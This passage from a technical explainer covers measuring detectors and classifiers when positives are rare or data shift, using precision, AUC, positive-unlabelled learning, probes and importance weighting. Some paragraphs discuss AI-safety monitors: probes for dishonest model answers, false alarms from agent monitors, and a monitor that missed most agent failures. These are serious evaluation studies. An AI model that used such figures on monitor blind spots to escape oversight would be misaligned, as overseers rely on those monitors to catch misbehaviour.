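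Precision also depends on the kind of negative. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. The formula gives the right precision only if the negatives in the test resemble those in real use.

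To estimate performance at 2% prevalence, an evaluator might discard positives until attacks make up 2% of the test set. An earlier version of Abbasi and colleagues' study did this, and the confidence interval for average precision was 2.46 times as wide as when they kept every positive and set prevalence to 2% in the formula.

On *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that use language models to check citations, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0% if 2% of citations are bad, only twice that of random flagging. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations but had a precision below 3%, because they also flagged more of the good ones than GPT-5.1 did.

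Teams seldom see the drop in precision, because they do not know which of their detector's flags are wrong. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) could check the flags because their detector looked for sudden price movements caused by US economic announcements, and official records showed which announcements had taken place.

| Days searched | Share with an announcement | Precision |
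|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets of days would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third, while the formula gave 17.7%. The formula's estimate was not quite a forecast because it used the recall measured on the third set, but the researchers had calculated the false positive rate separately, using random price movements. They could not have measured that rate on the first set, which contained no negatives.

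Developers run into the same problem when they collect positives by running a classifier over a large archive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 web documents that a safety classifier had placed in its most severe category. Only 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign, including source code and safety data sheets. The developers had deliberately chosen a setting that over-flagged so that they would miss little. A team that used those documents as examples of severe harm would train on about 26 real positives and 949 false ones.

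### What AUC leaves out

AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it doesn't depend on how rare positives are. It also averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that flag half of all traffic.

Two hypothetical detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently when positives are rare. The first scores 95% of positives above every negative and the other 5% no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The second scores 2.5% of negatives above every positive and the rest below every positive, so its AUC is also 0.975. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the first can catch 95% of positives without a false alarm. The second must flag 2.5% of negatives before it catches any positives, so its precision is at most 0.4%.

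In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, a second detector had an AUC of 0.936, not far above the first one's 0.879. Its precision at 2% prevalence was 23.8%, about three times the first detector's, though it caught fewer of the attacks (68%).

AUC is still the right measure for testing whether a detector separates two classes, or for comparing detectors before anyone knows the threshold or the prevalence in real use. Unlike precision, it can also be compared across test sets with different prevalences. A change in prevalence alone cannot change AUC, so if AUC differs between two datasets by more than chance, label shift cannot fully explain the difference. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) states this as a test for label shift.

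When positives are rare, many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally better and can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. For a monitor that will run at one threshold, recall at a low false positive rate and precision over a plausible range of prevalences are more useful than either area.

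### Correcting the odds when prevalence changes

Many classifiers output a probability, and that probability is also wrong if prevalence differs between the sampled distribution Q and the deployment distribution P. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds of a positive given x = [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] · π/(1 − π)

Under label shift, the ratio in square brackets is the same in Q and P. Only the last factor changes, so

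odds in P = odds in Q · [π_P/(1 − π_P)] / [π_Q/(1 − π_Q)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a conversation a 95% probability of being harmful, or odds of 19 to 1. If 1 in 1,000 conversations in real use is harmful, the corrected odds are 19 × 1/999, or about 0.019, which is a probability of 1.9%. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this correction prior probability adjustment. It does not change how the classifier ranks conversations, so it has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold.

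Small errors in the original probability can become large after the correction. With the same prevalences, an output of 99.9% becomes 50%, and an output of 99.99% becomes 91%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction doesn't change the size of the error in the logarithm of the odds. The error looks small beforehand because, near 100%, even a large error in the odds changes the probability very little.

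The correction needs accurate probabilities on Q and the prevalence in P, which developers can sometimes estimate from unlabelled cases (the next section explains how). It fails if the positives or negatives look different in real use. For example, it would not repair the probabilities if a developer had found the harmful conversations by keyword search.

### Four responses to the shortage

When positive examples are scarce, developers usually oversample them, give them more weight, write synthetic ones, or label a few and leave the other cases unlabelled. Each method makes the training distribution differ from real use in a different way.

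| Response | What developers do | Shift introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Copy positives or interpolate between them | Label shift; interpolation also changes what positives look like |
| Class weights | Count the loss on each positive several times | The equivalent of label shift, without changing the data |
| Synthetic positives | Write new positives, usually with a language model | Positives look different; also label shift if there are more of them |
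| Positive and unlabelled data | Label some positives and leave everything else unlabelled | Hidden positives count as negatives, a form of concept shift, unless the method allows for them |

Using 999 copies of each positive would turn a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 into an even split but add no information. The change in prevalence is known, so the odds correction can undo it. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, creates a new positive at a random point on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. This can produce impossible cases, such as a patient with a combination of laboratory values that never occurs.

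SMOTE is less useful than its popularity suggests. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared it with no resampling across many datasets and classifiers. SMOTE won 83.5% of comparisons on a score that combines recall with the share of negatives correctly classified, but only 49.7% on AUC. With two strong kinds of classifier, choosing a better threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the combined score. SMOTE therefore seems mainly to move the threshold, which developers can do directly without distorting the probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) found the same distortion in clinical prediction, where resampling made the predicted risks less accurate without better separating patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

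Some evidence favours oversampling. In a 2019 benchmark on 104 datasets, reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four classifiers tested, in one case from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include the strongest classifiers or tuned thresholds. Oversampling may still be worthwhile for a weak classifier.

Oversampling before splitting the data is a more serious mistake, because copies or blends of test cases end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications contain this mistake, based on a random sample of 300. They also cite an analysis of more than 20 studies that had reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth. The scores fell sharply when the analysts split the data before oversampling.

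Class weights avoid copying examples, but they may have little effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights change a deep network's decisions early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit all its training examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that weighting made no visible difference to deep networks on an imbalanced set of photographs. Correcting the odds for weights that had no effect would make the probabilities worse, so it is worth checking the network's outputs on ordinary data first.

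Synthetic positives can add variety, but only as much as the generator produces. Deshpande and colleagues tried *activation steering*, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to push its answers towards a chosen trait. They steered models towards answers that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful (contradicting or going beyond the text provided). They then replaced the real positives in each training set with these answers, trained a detector, and tested it on real answers.

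Detectors trained on steered answers beat detectors trained on answers from ordinary adversarial prompts in only 41 of 136 set-ups. The best steered set-up beat the prompted one for three of the four traits, but this comparison favours steering because the researchers tried at least 28 steered set-ups for each trait and only one prompted set-up. Stronger steering generally produced answers that expressed the trait more clearly but were more alike. Across set-ups, answers that expressed the trait more clearly tended to produce worse detectors. A detector trained on blatant, similar examples probably learns little about subtle ones.

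### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

A team often has a few confirmed positives and a large archive that nobody has checked. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 200 harmful conversations in an archive of 100,000. Some of the other 99,800 are harmful too, so treating them all as negatives mislabels some training examples. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is the study of how to train a classifier from confirmed positives and unlabelled data.

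Let y = 1 mean that a conversation is harmful, and s = 1 that reviewers have labelled it. An ordinary classifier trained to tell labelled conversations from unlabelled ones estimates Pr(s = 1 | x). Only harmful conversations can have a label, so

Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) · Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

The standard assumption is that the labelled positives are a random draw from all positives. The last factor is then a constant, c, the share of positives that have a label, and

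Pr(s = 1 | x) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x)

The classifier therefore ranks conversations correctly even though it learned from wrong labels, and dividing its output by c gives the probability of harm. If 1% of the archive is harmful, it contains 1,000 harmful conversations and c = 200/1,000 = 0.2. An output of 0.15 then means a 75% probability of harm. Bekker and Davis (2018) set out these results in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and note that the prevalence and c determine each other, so a team needs to know only one of them.

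The random-draw assumption is often false. The labelled positives tend to be those that are easier to obtain or more obvious, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. In the earlier example of the old filter, reviewers labelled every obvious harmful message but only 10% of the disguised ones. The classifier would then give 0.1 to a disguised message that is certainly harmful and 0.2 to an undisguised message with a 20% chance of being harmful, ranking them in the wrong order.

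If a positive case's chance of being labelled depends only on how clearly positive it is, and rises with it, the ranking of cases remains correct, as Bekker and Davis prove. Dividing by a single labelling rate c would still understate the probability of harm in doubtful cases. If the team knows the chance of being labelled for each kind of positive, and none is zero, it can correct for the differences during training.

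A safety monitor can leave researchers with no labelled positives from the group they want to study. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how to find false alarms among the sessions that monitors of AI agents have flagged. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. The positives in this problem are safe sessions. The team had some verified safe sessions, but the monitor had passed all of them, so none came from the flagged group.

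Yan and colleagues adjusted the verified sessions to look more like flagged ones and trained a model to rank the alarms for review. Reviewers who checked the top 5% would find 33.3% more false alarms than with the best existing method. The four test settings contained only 510 alarms, so the top 5% is about 26 and the gain is a few cases. The method assumes that flagged safe sessions resemble the verified ones closely enough for the adjustment to work, which a team can check only by labelling some alarms.

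### Probes trained on one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe can learn from a few positive examples when it has many negative ones. They used two tasks with enough labelled data to simulate a shortage of positives. The first was detecting spam in the Enron-Spam email collection with probes on Google's Gemma-2-9b. The second was detecting dishonest answers with probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes and then pressures the model to say something else.

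The researchers kept only cases in which the model could evidently give the right answer, so that the probes would detect spam and dishonesty rather than the model's mistakes. Some probes were simple linear classifiers, some compared a text's activations with the average for each class, and some learned how much weight to give each word. The researchers repeated each test with ten random selections of the data. For the main results they set no examples aside for tuning, because a team with three real cases of misbehaviour could not spare any.

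Each probe was trained either on equal numbers of positives and negatives or on the same positives with all available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 MASK answers). The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | AUC gain, 1–10 positives | Recall gain, 1–10 positives | AUC gain, 50–150 positives | Recall gain, 50–150 positives |
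|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Adding negative examples clearly helped when positives were scarcest and the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. This is plausibly because a probe trained on one spam email and one ordinary email can pick up any difference between them, such as length or topic. With 1,750 ordinary emails, it learns which of those differences also occur among ordinary emails.

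The team also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modelled on the one to ten real ones. For the five leading probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly what twice as many real emails would have achieved. Averaged over all 13 versions of the probes, tripling was best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, especially when there were very few real examples to start with. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. They did not try synthetic positives on the honesty task.

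In a further test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though there were exceptions. The researchers mention other limits, including that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and that they probed only one layer of each model.

On text messages, adding negatives to one to ten positives slightly raised AUC but lowered recall, and adding them to 50 to 150 positives lowered both. The extra negatives were all emails, so they may have taught the probe more about ordinary emails than about spam. Developers who find three cases of deception in one red-teaming exercise will want to detect deception in tasks unlike that exercise. The study shows that many negatives help a probe find more cases like those three, but not that they help it find deception in other settings.

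The test sets were half positive and half negative. This does not distort AUC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, since neither depends on prevalence, but it can mislead readers about what share of a monitor's alerts would be correct. A probe with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98.9% on such a test, but 0.9% if 1 in 10,000 answers were deceptive. To be useful at that prevalence, a probe needs a false positive rate near 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of negatives. Developers usually have that many, so they can test on all of them and calculate precision from the recall, the false positive rate and the expected prevalence.

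Recall is harder to check. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure it because they had many more labelled positives than they gave the probes. A team whose only positives are ten real cases of misbehaviour needs them for training, and even if it kept all ten for testing, its confidence interval for recall would be as wide as 55% to 100%. So although the experiment suggests that such a probe can work, the team would have little evidence that its own does.

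## Correcting an estimate by reweighting

Correcting the odds for a change in prevalence is an instance of *importance weighting*. This method gives each case in a sample from a distribution Q a weight that reflects how much more common the case is in the deployment distribution P than in Q, so that the weighted sample represents P. Evaluators can use the weights to estimate how a finished system will do in real use, and developers can use them to train a system. The arithmetic is the same for both, but weighting is much more dependable for evaluation than for training.

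### The weighted average

The expected error in real use is a sum over cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x, y) leaves the sum unchanged:

R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ Q(x, y) · [P(x, y) / Q(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

If each input has the same distribution of labels in both places, P(y | x) and Q(y | x) cancel in the square brackets. This leaves the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so that

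R_P(f) = Σ Q(x, y) · w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The right-hand side is an average over Q, so an evaluator can estimate it by multiplying the loss on each test case by its weight and averaging the results. This requires no labels from real use. Evaluators can also choose Q themselves, for instance by making a model produce rare harmful outputs more often and then reweighting the results to correct for the change.

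The derivation requires the relation between inputs and labels to be the same in P and Q, as it is by definition under covariate shift. It also requires full support, meaning that every input with nonzero probability in P also has nonzero probability in Q. Otherwise the weight involves a division by zero.

Suppose the test set for the misuse classifier has 900 short and 100 long conversations, and 60% of conversations in real use are long. The weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for short conversations and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for long ones. The classifier misjudges 18 short and 20 long conversations, so the weighted error is

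(18 × 0.44 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 = 12.8%

which is the error in real use.

With full support, the weights average 1 over Q. If the test had contained no long conversations, every short one would have a weight of 0.4, and the average would also be 0.4, showing that the test covered only 40% of real use. Evaluators often rescale their weights to average 1, which removes this warning. In this example, rescaling would give an estimated error of 2%.

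### The cost in precision

The weighted estimate depends heavily on the 100 long conversations. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size under weights:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

This formula uses only the weights, so it is a rule of thumb. The actual standard error here is about 2.4 percentage points, about what 190 random conversations from real use would give. This is less precise than the formula suggests because most of the classifier's mistakes are on the heavily weighted cases. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, derive the variance of a weighted estimate and show that each squared loss counts in proportion to its weight.

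Large weights can also make a single estimate misleading even though the method is unbiased. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 test conversations is long, so each long one has a weight of 600. About 82% of random test sets of 1,000 would contain no misjudged long conversation and would give an estimated error rate near 0.8%. The rest would give about 61% or more. The average over all test sets is still 12.8%, but an evaluator has only one test set and would probably conclude that the classifier is excellent.

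Kouw and Loog found a milder version of this in a simulation with 10,000 datasets, in which the data in real use were slightly more spread out than the sample. With two cases per dataset, about twice as many datasets gave an estimate below the average as above it. The imbalance had nearly disappeared at 32 cases per dataset, but they expect data with more than one dimension to need larger samples.

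### Estimating the weights

Evaluators rarely know P(x) and Q(x), but they usually have a sample from each. A standard way to estimate the weights is to pool the two samples and train a classifier to tell them apart. In a pool of n_P cases from real use and n_Q test cases, the expected numbers with input x are n_P · P(x) and n_Q · Q(x). If the classifier gives a probability c(x) that a case comes from real use, then

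w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (n_Q / n_P)

For example, if we pool 10,000 unlabelled conversations from real use with the 1,000 test conversations, the pool has 6,000 long conversations from real use and 100 from the test. The odds that a long conversation in the pool came from real use are therefore 60 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/10,000, the ratio of the sample sizes, gives the weight of 6.

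The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, and small errors matter most near 100%, because the odds rise from 99 to 1 at a probability of 99% to 999 to 1 at 99.9%. Other methods avoid the classifier. Kimura and Hino describe one, kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights so that the averages of many features in the weighted sample match those in real use. They warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

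A classifier that separates the samples perfectly gives no usable weights, because it has found no overlap between them. With text, this can happen for trivial reasons, such as a new formatting marker in every real conversation. Irrelevant differences that separate the samples only partly still make the estimate less precise. Suppose that 10% of test conversations and 60% of real ones come from phones, and that the device is unrelated to a conversation's length or to the mistakes of the classifier being evaluated. Including the device in the weights would leave the expected estimate at 12.8% but cut the effective sample size from 265 to about 70.

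In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) therefore recommend reducing the number of features before computing weights. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) go further by training a neural network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the label, and computing the weights from those numbers. They prove that this can improve accuracy if the compressed version keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label.

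For evaluation, the features must also keep whatever affects the system's mistakes. If phone users make more typing errors and the misuse classifier handles those badly, the features must include the device, even though it has no effect on the correct label. Leaving it out would make the estimate more precise but biased.

### Capping the weights

Evaluators often *clip* weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. This adds bias but reduces variance. With a limit of 3 in the example, long conversations count as 43% of real use instead of 60%, and the estimate falls to 9.7% on average. The table shows the bias and standard error, in percentage points, for two sizes of test set in which 10% of conversations are long. The last column combines them into a typical total error (the root mean square).

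| Test conversations | Largest weight | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | −3.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 3 | −3.1 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

Clipping improves the estimate with 100 conversations but worsens it with 1,000, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias from clipping. The clipping limit should therefore rise with the size of the sample. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that if the limit grows at the right rate, a system trained with clipped weights can learn almost as fast as if there were no shift, even when the true weights have no upper bound.

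Clipping can be dangerous in a safety evaluation because it reduces the largest weights, which belong to the cases that the test under-represents. If the system fails on those cases, as here, clipping makes it look safer than it is. An evaluator who clips should report the result with and without clipping.

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the loss. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, fit a model g(x) to the labelled cases, average its predictions over unlabelled cases from real use, and use the weights only to correct its errors:

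estimate = average of g(x) over P + average of w(x) · [ℓ − g(x)] over Q

Suppose g predicts an error of 2% for short conversations and 15% for long ones. The first term is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.8%. The weighted correction adds 0.1 × 6 × 5% = 3%, which gives 12.8% again. The gain in precision depends on how well g predicts individual mistakes. Statisticians call this estimate *doubly robust* because it is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

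### Estimating prevalence from a detector's flags

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. A positive example gets the prevalence in P divided by the prevalence in Q, and a negative gets the same ratio for negatives. The evaluator therefore needs the prevalence in real use, π, and can estimate it from the share of cases that a detector flags there, f. Flags come from both classes:

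f = π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (f − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It requires the recall and the false positive rate (FPR) to be the same in real use as in the test, which label shift implies. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails if the two rates are equal, since the detector then flags positives and negatives equally often.

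If the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,890 of a million conversations (1.089%), the estimated prevalence is 0.089/89 = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. But 9,990 of those flags are false and only 900 are correct, so a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false positive rate is actually 1.1%, the formula gives −0.01%, an impossible prevalence. If it is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the original estimate. At a prevalence of 30%, the same change from 1% to 1.1% would lower the estimate only to 29.9%.

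An estimate of a 1% false positive rate from 10,000 verified harmless conversations has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prevalence. Reducing the error to 0.01 points would take about a million conversations. If a team saved effort by assuming that all ordinary traffic is harmless, it would measure a "false positive rate" of 1.089% and conclude that the prevalence is zero.

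In a well-known 2020 study of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. The test's false positive rate was estimated at 0.5%, from 2 errors in 401 known negatives. With a recall of 80%, the formula gives a prevalence of about 1.3%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data were statistically compatible with a prevalence of zero, because the false positive rate could have been high enough to explain all the positives. If the false positive rate was 0.5%, the plausible range for prevalence was 0.4% to 1.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) puts the prevalence between 0.09% and 3.51%.

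Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and give a standard error that combines the uncertainty in all three measured rates. With a million conversations from real use, 10,000 verified negatives and 100 verified positives, the estimate of 0.1% has a standard error of about 0.11 points, almost all of it from uncertainty in the false positive rate. Their rule for dividing a labelling budget gives about 29 negatives for each positive in this case.

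Labelling random conversations can be more efficient. If reviewers labelled 10,100 conversations from real use, the standard error would be about 0.03 points. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers, none of the seven language-model judges gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly.

The formula is more useful for tracking changes. The same error in the false positive rate affects every month's estimate, so it largely cancels when a team subtracts one month from another. With a million conversations a month, the standard error of the difference is under 0.02 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would be clear even if the team couldn't estimate either level accurately, provided that the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

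Lee and colleagues also show that several other corrections fail when prevalence changes. One common method takes the flag rate in real use and adds the average difference between labels and flags in the labelled data. If half the labelled conversations are harmful, the detector flags 45.5% of them, so the difference is 4.5 points. Adding that to the real-use flag rate of 1.089% gives an estimated prevalence of 5.6%, when the true value is 0.1%. The method works well if the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic, and can then be more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

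Dividing by recall minus the false positive rate magnifies errors when the detector is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler used language models to grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. In biology, one judge's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the better model look worse, and the result could appear highly certain. A safety team takes the same risk if it measures a monitor's error rates on one model and uses them to estimate how often the next model misbehaves.

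Reweighting can't correct an estimate when the monitor flags no cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model monitoring agents that handle transactions missed about four in five known patterns of failure and flagged no cases in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about prevalence. That is right if the monitor's recall is unknown, but with a known recall of 20%, no flags in a large sample would still set an upper limit on prevalence.

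The same reasoning applies to detectors that sort cases into many classes. An evaluator measures how often the detector mistakes each class for each of the others, then finds the class frequencies that would produce the outputs seen in real use. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this method. The method fails if the detector never predicts some class, though using the detector's predicted probabilities or merging classes may help.

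### When weights help in training

Weighting in an evaluation changes only the average, whereas weighting in training can change the resulting system, depending on how flexible the model is.

The two misuse classifiers show why. A makes fewer mistakes on short conversations and B makes fewer on long ones. If a developer could choose only between them, weighting would change the choice from A (3.8% error against 4.4%) to B (6.4% against 12.8%). But a more flexible model might behave like A on short conversations and like B on long ones. Its error would be lower than either classifier's on any mix of short and long conversations, so the developer would choose it with or without weights.

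Gogolashvili and colleagues prove a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both simple and very flexible models. If the model can represent the true relation between input and label, it learns that relation as the data grow, with or without weights. Unweighted training may then be better because its results vary less. If the model can't represent the relation, training needs the weights to reach the best approximation for P.

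Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that when the model can represent the true relation, no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. Their result covers models with a fixed number of parameters and enough data. They argue that it applies approximately to modern systems because these are so flexible. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious, since even a very flexible model may be unable to represent a relation that changes abruptly. A skewed sample can still do harm, because in Ge and colleagues' analysis the error grows when Q contains little information about what matters in P.

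Experiments on deep networks give another reason to doubt the value of weighting training examples. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. Even extreme weights therefore made no more difference than changing the starting point. They found the same when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

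The likely explanation is that a network that can classify every training example correctly has no mistakes to trade off. Theory for simple linear networks shows that, once the classes are separated, the boundary between them depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation restored some of the weights' effect, but that effect then depended partly on the strength of the penalty, which makes it hard to control.

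Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, that the problem depends on the loss function. Weights continue to affect the result if the loss shrinks more slowly as the model becomes more confident. Networks trained with such a loss matched or beat well-tuned alternatives on two kinds of shift. However, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the negative theoretical results to wide networks and to methods that adjust the weights during training.

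In the most recent attempt, Jiao and colleagues first train a network to compress the input, then estimate the weights, and finally train a weighted predictor on the compressed inputs. This method had the highest average accuracy across six datasets of the four variants they tested. The result supports combining compression with weights, but it is weaker evidence about whether weights help when developers fine-tune a large language model that can fit all its training data. For a misuse classifier built that way, collecting more long conversations is safer than giving the existing ones more weight.

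### Bounding what the weights miss

Weights can only correct for differences that the evaluator has recorded. Lin and colleagues, whose division of shift into observed and unobserved parts came up earlier, give a limit on how far the unobserved part can move a doubly robust estimate:

|estimate − true error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The evaluator can measure two of the terms. The first, σ, is the typical gap between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the recorded features. The second, ν, is the square root of the average squared weight, and ν² equals the number of test cases divided by the effective sample size. A large shift in the recorded features raises ν, and so also increases the error that unrecorded features could cause in the estimate.

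The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y is high if they explain much of the remaining variation in the loss, C_D is high if including them would change the weights a lot, and ρ is high if these two effects are correlated. An omitted variable biases the estimate only if it both affects the system's mistakes and differs in frequency between Q and P. If any of the three terms is zero, the weighted estimate is correct.

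For the misuse classifier, σ is about 0.18 and ν about 1.94, so the limit is 36 percentage points times the product of the unknown terms. The formula does not give a value for this product, so the limit depends on the value assumed. Lin and colleagues got their best training results with assumed products of 0.06 for hate speech and 0.8 for emotional tone. If the product here were 0.06, the true error could differ from 12.8% by up to 2 points, and if it were 0.8, by up to 29 points.

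When labels from the new distribution are available, the evaluator can find how strong the omitted variables must be to explain the remaining error. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 on the altered mathematics problems, where the standard correction had overestimated its performance. They raised the assumed strength until the bound reached the model's true performance. The strength needed was much higher for problems with changed logic than for those with only surface changes.

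They also repeated the calculation with several numerical representations of the problems. Representations from the smaller language models that barely distinguished the original problems from the hard ones gave a ν² close to 1, its value when there is no shift. GPT-4.1's representation showed a much larger difference and left the least for omitted variables to explain. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the shift is small or that the chosen features don't capture it.

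When a team has no labels from real use, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a known feature to see how much it matters. Hiding conversation length would lower the misuse classifier's estimated error from 12.8% to 3.8%, a change of 9 points. If the team thinks no unrecorded variable matters more than length, it could report a rough range of 3.8% to 21.8%. The upper end happens to equal the true error in the version of the example where users' long conversations are also harder. But a variable nobody thought to record could still matter more than length, and the team would need labelled cases from real use to find it.

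## Detecting a shift and testing under it

Reweighting corrects for differences that an evaluator has already recorded, such as conversation length. Someone must first notice that the test set differs from real use. Unlabelled cases are enough to detect many differences, but not to determine how much they matter.

### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a version that trains a classifier to tell the samples apart, as evaluators also do to estimate importance weights. To compare a test set with real use, the steps are:

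1. Pool equal numbers of cases from the test set (Q) and from real use (P), and mark each case with its source.
2. Split the pool at random into a training part and a held-out part, keeping related cases on the same side.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source of each case.
4. Measure how well it separates the held-out cases. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used accuracy. AUC also works, with the cases from real use as the positives.
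5. Compare the result with chance. If P and Q are the same, accuracy and AUC should both be close to 0.5. With n held-out cases, chance accuracy has a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases. An accuracy above 52.6% would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In the misuse example, 60% of conversations in real use are long, compared with 10% in the test set. A classifier that attributes long conversations to real use and short ones to the test set is right about 60% of real-use conversations and 90% of test-set conversations, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 75%. Its AUC is also 0.75.

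An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference, but one may still exist. The classifier may be too simple, its inputs may omit the variable that changed, or the sample may be too small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, the test detects the shift only 35% of the time with 1,000 held-out cases and 88% of the time with 5,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes this low power to using part of the sample for training and to counting each case only as right or wrong, which discards information.

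The test works well on large differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to compare papers from different subject areas of a machine-learning conference. The test detected the difference essentially every time in all five comparisons, using 138 to 394 held-out examples. When both samples came from the same area, it reported a difference only 0.2% of the time. An evaluator can also look at the cases the classifier labels most confidently, which often reveals what has changed.

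### Whether a detected shift matters

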